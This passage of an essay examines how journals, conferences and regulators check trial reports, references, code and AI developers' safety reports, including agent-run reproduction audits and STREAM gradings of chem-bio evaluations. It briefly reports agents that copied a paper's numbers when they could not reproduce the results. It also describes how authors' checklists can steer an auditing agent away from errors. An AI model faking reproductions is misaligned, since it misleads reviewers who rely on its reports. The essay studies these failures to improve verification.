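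The trial was very small, with one checker at one journal. The journal rejected three manuscripts from each group after review, and the researchers had to assume scores for them. The benefit disappears under the least favourable assumptions, but those require all three rejected manuscripts in the normal group to have reached a perfect score, and none of the nine revised ones did so through review. The trial measured only completeness, not accuracy.

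His check differed from the failed reminders in several ways at once. He had no other task, he knew the guideline, he told authors which details to add, and his requests reached them through the editor who would decide on their paper. In the reminder trials, a reviewer could ignore the email without anyone noticing, and a reviewer in PRE-REPORT could read the data sheet and leave it out of the review.

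No trial has tested these differences separately, but the specific request probably accounts for much of the effect. In the BioMed Central journals, authors nearly always supplied details about randomisation or blinding when a reviewer asked for them. Reviewers who receive an email may still not ask, whereas Blanco asked every time he found a gap.

Speich and colleagues write that an expert checker strongly improved reporting in two randomised trials, this one and an earlier one led by Erik Cobo. Blanco and colleagues, who include Cobo, describe the earlier result as only slightly positive and smaller than expected. Their account deserves more weight because Cobo led that trial. Strong evidence for a large effect would require a bigger trial.

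The main obstacle to these checks is the time they take. Blanco's check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. A journal that sent 500 trial reports a year for review would need about 725 hours, a little less than half of one full-time job. A large publisher could staff this, but a small journal run by volunteers would find it harder. The journal *Trials* already has expert reviewers who check reporting.

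Having ordinary reviewers do this check would be cheaper, but some editors worry that reviewers who have to look for missing items will say less about whether a study is important or new. A separate checker avoids this. An office assistant could at least check that the checklist was submitted. Among the 28 trial reports that *BMJ Open* sent for review while Blanco was recruiting, four had no checklist, although the journal required one.

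The same approach could work for registries. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a pilot in which five researchers compared 21 manuscripts from two journals with their registered plans and wrote recommendations for the authors. Their first procedure was slow and gave inconsistent results, so they replaced it with eight guiding questions. With these, checking a clinical trial took a median of 28 minutes.

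Authors addressed most of the comments, but the pilot had no control group, so it is unclear how much it brought the papers closer to their plans. Getting journals to take part may be harder than finding discrepancies. The team invited 18 journals, of which five agreed and only two sent any manuscripts.

### Does a completed checklist make reviewers less watchful?

In 2018, Blanco and colleagues suspected that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers, but they did not test this. The later trial at *BMJ Open* could not test it either, because every manuscript in it had a completed checklist.

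A direct experiment would be fairly simple. A journal could send reviewers a manuscript with deliberate omissions, include a fully ticked checklist for a random half of the reviewers, and count how many omissions each group reported. None of the trials described here did this.

The indirect evidence that checklists make reviewers less careful is thin. In Mathieu's survey, only 13 (3%) of the 386 reviewers who had not looked at the registry said they had assumed the journal had already done so. They made the same kind of mistake, trusting a check that may never have happened. In IICARus, the randomised trial of the animal research checklist, papers in the checklist group were no less complete overall than the others. If the checklist made reviewers less careful there, the harm did not outweigh any good it did. The idea is plausible, but journals shouldn't abandon checklists because of it.

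### References to papers that do not exist

Checking allocation concealment takes some training, but almost anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, published a list of 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers with the company's software and confirmed the listed cases by hand. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% of those scanned.

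Some of these references looked wrong even without a search. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Several had a row of Xs in place of part of an identification number. A single paper contained at least 13 of the 100. Three to five people had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), and NeurIPS had told reviewers to flag fabricated references.

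GPTZero profits if conferences worry about this problem, and not every item on its list is entirely made up. One entry cites a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. A careless person could have made those mistakes without a language model, but carelessness is a less likely explanation for an author listed as "Firstname Lastname".

The NeurIPS board replied that working out the implications would take much more effort. It said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". The full statement, printed in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, gives the example of an author who asks a model to format a partly remembered reference.

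In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica objected that a conference should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented result, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. The board is right that a bad reference doesn't change the experiments, and an invented result would usually do far more damage. But she is also right that authors who didn't check their references give readers reason to wonder what else they didn't check.

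The list can't show what share of fabricated references reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many they caught in the thousands of papers NeurIPS rejected. Reviewers with limited time may also reasonably check the method and ignore the bibliography. Still, an instruction to flag false references evidently did not ensure that anyone looked for them.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the number of papers with such references at language processing conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from about 0.3% to 2.6% of papers. Matching the references' titles against databases was enough to detect them.

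ACL, the association behind these conferences, did something similar before publishing the papers from its 2026 meeting. Reviewers had already caught many false references, and the conference had rejected the submissions that contained them. Organisers then ran software on the final versions of the accepted papers and had senior members of the programme committee confirm every problem it flagged. They found more than 100 papers citing work that did not exist, and rejected them all.

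As at *BMJ Open*, specific people had the job of checking, and authors could not ignore the result. The 2026 guidelines for the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets hold authors responsible for verifying their citations. That is reasonable, but the rule still depends on someone checking whether authors follow it.

### Can language models find what is missing?

Software can look up a reference in a database, but it can find an omission only by comparing the paper with what it should have contained. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on 150 published trials. Two trained experts had independently judged each paper on 37 items from the 2010 checklist, with a third settling disagreements. Across all the papers, they rated 70% of the items as adequately reported, 15% as inadequately reported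 or missing, and 15% as not applicable.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.887 at recognising adequately reported items, but a program that marked every item as adequately reported without reading anything would have scored about 0.82, because most items were.

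The best score for identifying inadequate or missing items, which editors most need to know about, was only 0.385. A model would get that score if it found 38.5% of the gaps and 38.5% of the gaps it reported were real. GPT-4o scored 0.166.

The models often marked an item as not applicable because the paper did not mention it. If a paper mentioned no changes to the trial's methods, for example, they marked the item on such changes as not applicable, while the experts counted the omission as a failure to report. The models also counted descriptions of how investigators generated the random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it.

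These scores probably understate what current models can do. The newest models in the test were from 2025, and He and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and no information from the papers' figures and tables. A stronger model could perhaps draft requests like Blanco's, which a person would then confirm and send to the authors. That might cut the 87 minutes considerably, but nobody in these studies tried it.

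Even a model that caught every omission would only compare the checklist with the text, so it could not verify whether the staff had used the envelopes that a paper describes.

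## What turns up when someone checks the data or the code?

Medical journals seldom ask authors for the data behind a trial report. One exception is *Anaesthesia*. John Carlisle, a hospital anaesthetist who screened trials for the journal, examined all 526 trials it considered between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual patients' results for 153 of them and only the manuscripts for the rest.

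The table shows how often Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, judged that a trial contained false data, and how often he called a trial a "zombie", meaning the false data were fatal to the whole trial.

| What Carlisle had | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient spreadsheet | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 2% | 1% |
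| All trials | 526 | 14% | 8% |

He had expected perhaps one trial in ten to be a zombie. He identified one in four as zombies when he had the spreadsheet, and almost none when he didn't.

Carlisle looked for impossible values, wrong calculations, material copied from other papers, and blocks of numbers that recurred in different rows or columns. Repeated blocks are easy to see in a spreadsheet but nearly invisible in an article. Suppose a researcher measures pain in 20 patients, pastes their rows in twice more and reports a group of 60. The mean stays the same and the standard deviation hardly changes, so the table looks ordinary. But the confidence interval shrinks by almost half, because it is calculated as if there were 60 patients.

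With only a summary table, Carlisle could still test whether patients had been assigned to groups at random. If they had, the groups' average ages and weights should differ by about as much as chance would produce. Groups that match too closely or differ too much, across many such measurements, suggest that somebody invented the figures or did not randomise. The test works best against large-scale fabrication. In 2012 Carlisle applied it to one researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. A single trial may report too few measurements for the test to reveal much.

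### How many trials are false?

Later papers cite different rates from Carlisle's study. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* gives 14%, while *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* gives 44%, the rate among trials with spreadsheets. The true rate among the journal's submissions is probably between the two, though both depend on one man's judgement. The lower figure misses any problems that went undetected in the 373 manuscripts without spreadsheets, and the higher one is probably inflated because the journal at first requested spreadsheets mainly when a manuscript already looked suspicious.

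Submissions to one anaesthesia journal are a poor guide to medicine as a whole. A researcher may send a fabricated trial to several journals in turn, so it can count among the submissions to each. Published trials have at least been accepted by a journal, but that is limited reassurance. Carlisle rejected every zombie trial, and almost three years later most of them had appeared in other journals, some with different data from those he had seen.

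*Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* reports no sign of widespread non-random allocation in another specialty. However, the researchers had only published summaries, and Carlisle also found very little when working only from summaries. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* raises the broader objection that odd figures in a paper can show that something is wrong, but only an investigation can establish whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake.

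Readers also can't easily tell which trials deserve an investigation. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) examined trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* and found that the problematic ones each came from a single hospital or centre and tended to have fewer authors. Many unproblematic trials also fit that description, and nothing else reliably separated the two groups. Identifying a problematic trial often depended on having the patient data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months in 2023 and 2024, the journal requested anonymised data and statistical code for every trial it sent for review.

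People who pool published trials for medical guidelines usually don't have the trials' data spreadsheets, so they have developed screening tools, such as TRACT, that rely mostly on public information. With INSPECT-SR, a newer tool, systematic reviewers check retraction notices, how investigators ran and registered the trial, and whether its text and results are plausible.

Screening can change medical conclusions. *Publishers' Response* describes a team that applied a similar tool to 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research and judged that 95 (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six. A team developing a guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of the eligible trials for failing such criteria.

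A genuine trial can fail a screen because nobody registered it in advance, and a carefully fabricated one can pass, so these rates do not mean that a quarter or half of trials are fake. It may be worth excluding some honest trials from a guideline, but the results of a screen are weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### Running the code before publication

A checker who has the data may still be unable to repeat the analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 independent teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because they then had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded.

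In machine learning, a checker can sometimes repeat the whole experiment because the experiment is a program. Dong and colleagues tried this on 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. The conference required authors to address any problems found in the audit before it would publish their papers.

Authors first completed a checklist with a row for each table and figure, listing the script and exact command that produced the result, the expected output, the running time, and how closely the numbers should match the paper. They also stated whether the code reproduced the result fully, partly or not at all. These claims are much easier to test than a claim to have described the methods, because the checker can run the command.

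An AI agent then did so, with a limit of 30 minutes for each result. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything, and a person approved each request before it was sent. Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but its script prints 0.64 and 0.36. The authors reply that they forgot to take the square root, and the corrected script prints the published numbers.

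The real audit covered 133 tables and figures, and the code produced fresh output for 48 of them. Most of the 85 failures gave no reason to suspect the authors. The agent judged that 68 called for no action, for example because the authors had disclosed that they could not share private data. The most common obstacle overall was a lack of time or computing power. But three of the 48 successful runs did call for action, because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

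That left 20 requests, spread over ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were about a single paper, whose authors admitted that their submission lacked several scripts they had listed on the checklist. This was another falsely ticked item, but this time someone caught it before publication.

All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The conference closed all 20 issues, but in six cases the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the result. The audit therefore made the papers easier to check, but a closed issue does not prove that the published number is right.

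### How authors' statements steer the checker

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the checklist influenced the agent. They audited the ten papers that had received requests, which contained 39 tables and figures, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent called for action in 68 of 117 assessments (58%) with completed checklists and in 84 of 117 (72%) with blank ones.

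Fewer requests can be an improvement, because asking for the full experiment wastes time when authors have explained that they can release only a demonstration. With a completed checklist, the agent could also hold authors to a promise. One paper's checklist listed a script that calculated the numbers in a plot, but the script was missing, and the agent demanded it in all three audits with the completed checklist. In one audit with a blank checklist, the agent noticed the same gap but didn't ask for the script.

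In another paper, the checklist led the agent to miss a mistake. The authors had written that their code assembled a table from saved results, so the agent only assembled the table. In one audit without the checklist's directions, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data. The table matched the published one, but that code used a different threshold from the one described in the paper.

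A dishonest author could exploit this by directing the agent to a script that works. The risk is similar to the one at NeurIPS in 2024, where better-written justifications persuaded an assistant that never ran any code. The evidence from STAI-X is limited because it comes from ten papers already known to have problems. The number of requests the agent made also varied from 21 to 25 even when it had identical completed checklists. Still, the completed checklists led to fewer requests in all three repeats. A conference could have one agent inspect the code before it sees the authors' directions, though some of the extra requests will be needless.

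### Larger audits and a mistaken accusation

MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, ran a similar check, in which authors fixed or explained the problems an agent had found. Dong and colleagues note that for some papers, the agent read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the training. This saves a great deal of computing but relies on records from the people under review.

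The AI company Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv invited anyone to check papers from ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Volunteers used AI coding agents to test each paper's main claims. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* called for a public record of each attempt. Hugging Face offered $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible in these attempts. Many other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or volunteers had the resources for only a small version of the experiment.

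The volunteers found some real errors, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different objective from the one in its equations. But for 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was incorrect after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

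At STAI-X, a person reviewed each complaint before the authors received it, and the authors could answer in a private repository. It is better to discover a confusion of units there than after the paper is on a public list of failures. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and appear to confirm results they haven't reproduced. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social science papers in which agents that lacked the materials for a reproduction sometimes copied the numbers from the paper.

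SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. Only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced, and only 34 had more than 40%. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) reports these figures out of 105 completed reproductions, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports them out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. On either count, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark.

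程 rightly warns against treating a failed reproduction as fraud. Some code had missing files or relied on software that had since changed, and four papers depended on models that were no longer available. Other discrepancies are harder to excuse. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%, which no reviewer could have learned from the paper.

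Checking the code without repeating the experiments takes less work and can still find such mismatches. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Among the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, the agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly code that was missing or did something different from what the paper described. It could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers.

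Iversen and colleagues had 11 researchers assess 120 of the agent's findings. The researchers judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. These results are encouraging about the risk of false accusations, but they don't show how many problems the agent missed.

### What a check costs

Cost estimates vary widely because the checks differ. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from materials released by researchers. The agent succeeded on 44 of 60 tasks, at an average of 45 cents and 48 minutes each, and helped uncover 20 new errors. 机器之心 reports a median cost of about $8,900 per paper for SAI's full reproductions, with 17 papers above $100,000.

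A conference could run quick checks on every paper and reserve full audits for a random sample or for results on which a lot depends. Even a small chance of an audit would give authors a reason to keep their files in order.

Data and code can be checked only if authors share them. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they examined. They put the share at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference. That is far below the 87% in Iversen's sample, which contained only empirical papers from a single conference. Some authors have good reasons to withhold material, such as patients' privacy or licence restrictions. A conference could arrange confidential access, as some AI developers do for outside reviewers, but it would need people it trusts to do the checking.

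Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to require less sensitive material from authors: their software's training logs, the model's predictions and the short program that scores them. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and run the scoring program. The conference would then publish a rating of whether the material agreed with the paper. In a test with five experienced reviewers, running a short program took about five minutes, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

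This would catch a wrong formula or a mistyped score with very little effort. But as Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge, an author could forge the predictions, and the scoring program would still compute the published number from them. The author could also forge the logs, since they are files under the author's control.

### Proof that an experiment ran

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, May 2026) proposes that software, rather than the author, keep the record of an experiment. Keita and Homan built a program for this, K-Veritas, which an author starts by typing "kveritas run" before the usual command. It records what the experiment prints, fingerprints the code before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and graphics card use every second.

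When the run ends, K-Veritas reduces the whole record to a hash, a 64-character string that would change if anyone altered a single letter of the record. It sends only the hash to an independent service, which signs it with a key the author never has. Anyone can later check the signature against the record. The service never receives the training data, so the method protects privacy better than an audit that needs the files.

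Keita and Homan express the guarantee as a probability. Let R be the record of the real run, and let R\* be any record that an author presents with a signature σ\*. Then

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash.

The left side is the chance that an altered record passes verification. The two terms on the right are the chances of forging the signature and of finding a second record with the same hash. Both are practically zero.

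The inequality protects a record only after K-Veritas has made it. An author who controls the computer's operating system could feed the program false measurements, and one with money to spare could run a computationally demanding script that prints whatever numbers she likes. Keita and Homan concede both points but reply that inventing a result now takes only a text editor, whereas with signed records it would take real computing or considerable technical skill. Their argument is reasonable, since a deterrent can work without being perfect.

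Signed records could also help readers tell when a paper reports only its best run. K-Veritas counts every run it observes, including failed ones, so a reader could see that a score was the best of ten. It can't count runs made without it. A conference that wanted a complete count would have to persuade authors to use the program from the start of a project, when they have the least reason to think about reviewers.

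Keita and Homan expect that making signed records compulsory would take three to eight years. They would start with a voluntary badge and want several independent services, so that no single organisation decides which results count as genuine. Conferences should also have someone other than the inventors attack the system before relying on it.

Demand for such records may grow as AI agents write more papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 and concluded that checking only the final manuscript has serious limits. A signed record would at least show that an agent had run the experiment it described.

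A K-Veritas signature would not establish that the experiment was good or that the data were real. If the researcher who pasted 20 patients into a spreadsheet three times ran her analysis under K-Veritas, she would receive a valid signature.

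## What do AI developers' safety reports disclose?

Outsiders who want to check an AI developer's safety claims usually have only its model reports and risk reports, whereas auditors of machine-learning papers can often run the code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind normally publish a model report with each new model. Company staff write it, often on a tight commercial schedule and sometimes with contributions from outside testers. Some developers also write risk reports, which draw on test results and evidence about safeguards.

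Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests because they don't have the same model. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The developer can test a version with the safeguards removed, but an outsider who puts the same questions to the public version may only get refusals. These show that the safeguards worked on those questions, but they reveal little about what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards.

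Developers also keep many of the test questions secret, since some would help an attacker and a model that had seen them in training could answer from memory. OpenAI's model report *GPT-5.5 Instant* gives results on the company's own set of conversations, which represent difficult cases from its production data. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Testing on these cases probably makes the model look worse than it is, but readers cannot judge how much worse without seeing the conversations.

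Outsiders don't have the logs, which record what the model did during each test. A model that scored 40% might not have known the other answers, might have refused to give them, or might have given them in a format the grading program couldn't read. Someone with the logs could find out which in an afternoon.

### A standard for reporting dangerous abilities

Without any of this, readers depend on how fully the developer describes its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these descriptions after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that measure abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

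| Group | Criteria | Example of what a model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested and the safeguards active at the time |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty of the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
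| Interpretation of results | 5 | The results that would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Elicitation means getting a model to do as well as it can, for instance by improving the instructions or giving it more time to reason. Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, three concern human graders and three concern automatic ones.

A grader marks each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). McCaslin and colleagues wanted the standard to be hard to satisfy superficially, so they ask about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than vaguer questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed. The information must be in the model report itself, even if the test's creators have published it elsewhere.

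Developers can leave out details that would be dangerous to publish and still get credit, but they must give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them in the report. This is the only verification the standard includes, and it is limited.

Like the makers of CONSORT, McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that they are grading reporting. A model report can meet every criterion even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws. They add that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

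### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports, published between April and June 2025, were among the most detailed available.

The researchers graded the reporting of each test separately, so a report has several scores. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test scored 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's scored 5 of 19.

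Developers could fill many of the gaps in their reports by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion partially, and for eight, at least one satisfied it fully. All three companies used some form of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

That last omission could easily mislead a reader. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which made its results look like a moderate improvement on its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so that comparison exaggerates the model's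 ability.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these, one of which is to include a sample question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether a good score required a model to recall facts or to plan a series of steps. One example, with the name of the pathogen blacked out, would have made this much clearer.

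Second, the reports gave too little detail about elicitation to show how hard the testers had tried to get a high score. A low score is reassuring only if they tried hard.

The third is a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 55% on a test and concludes that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the company announced beforehand that a score of 60% or more would call for further testing, the result supports its conclusion. If it chose the threshold after seeing the score, it might have drawn the same conclusion from a score of 65%. Investigators name a clinical trial's primary outcome in advance for the same reason.

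Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how it would combine the results into an overall verdict. Reed and colleagues want developers to give an indicative list of results that would suggest a higher risk, which they could revise as they learned more, rather than commit to a formula. That seems a modest request, since a company that decides whether a model is safe to release must have some idea of what would change its decision.

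All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. It came out after the model reports, so the developers could not have been following it. The grading also required judgement. Two people independently graded most of the tests, though only one did the first grading for Gemini, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. The counts are a rough guide at best, because stating the number of questions in a test adds as much to them as stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

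### One virology test, two results

The test all three companies used is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It measures how well a model can work out what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at this work.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and o1 tied. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

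A simplified example shows why the harder version can reveal a difference. Suppose each question lists five statements, and the model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81% of individual statements will get a whole question right with probability

0.81^5 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

A model that is right about 85% of them will do so with probability

0.85^5 ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

A four-point improvement on individual statements becomes a nine-point improvement on whole questions. The harder version would therefore detect progress better, but it would also make that progress look larger.

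Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, the score beyond which better models stop improving. But both models still got 41% of the questions wrong, so a ceiling that low would need an explanation, such as ambiguous questions. Luck may also have contributed to the tie, but OpenAI gave no labelled confidence intervals for this test, so readers can't tell how much. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

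SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI had released the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. OpenAI also correctly stated which format it had used for the virology test, but it did not explain how that format might affect the result. It did so for another test in the same report, where it clearly described replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. Readers could still have missed real progress in a dangerous ability, even though the virology result was accurate and correctly labeled.

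### What newer reports contain

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 model report. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and at least one recent report includes several of the items they looked for. The biological weapons section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that the developer ran every automated benchmark three times, at the highest available reasoning effort and with a limit of 65,536 tokens (units of text) per response. It also names the three models that graded free-form answers and explains that, under exact-match scoring, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one, the kind of detail that mattered so much for o3.

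The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than individual reports. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Information sharing was one of six areas graded, so a company could improve its grade without publishing anything more about its tests.

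Documentation is often thinner for open-weight models, though anyone can download and test these models themselves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields about safety. But these fields often contained only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. Because that warning applies to nearly every language model, readers learn almost nothing from it about the particular model they are considering.

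For the largest survey of test results, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that collects results from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, and shows which details are missing. By June 2026 the tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, it lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the maximum response length or the temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

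In 180 cases, the tool had results for the same model and benchmark from both the developer and an independent tester. The independent entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Developers probably disclose more than these figures suggest, because a setting may appear in the original report but not in the database. The database also covers all kinds of benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about safety tests in particular.

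For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of those differences may come from mismatched names, since the software identified benchmarks correctly only 77% of the time in a sample. But differences in how organisations run a test can also change its score considerably, as they did for o3, and a reader who has only one developer's number can't detect this.

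### Who must check what developers publish?

Until recently, developers could decide what to disclose. Several American states now require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around this approach. The rules differ much more on whether anyone has to check the results.

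| Rule or commitment | Status | Must anyone check the developer's statements? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No routine check required |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A state office must monitor compliance, but there is no required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Yes, an independent auditor must check compliance every year |
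| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in 2025 | Outside testing in many cases; the EU's AI Office can investigate |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors |

California's law places its main duties on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train the most computationally demanding models. The text in force in January 2026, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to follow their own frameworks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary need not include a sample question or the number of runs, so a developer could satisfy the law while meeting very few of STREAM's criteria.

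The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore examine the redacted passages later, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

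*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement of the California law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It argues that the law trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Both descriptions can be right, because having the power to verify claims does not oblige those bodies to use it. Even *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

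A dispute over OpenAI shows that outsiders can check a developer's safety reports against its commitments using only published documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found none of these tiers in the reports on OpenAI's next three major releases.

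OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but omitting them would still seem to conflict with the law's requirement to publish summaries of the assessments and their results, though a court might read the law differently.

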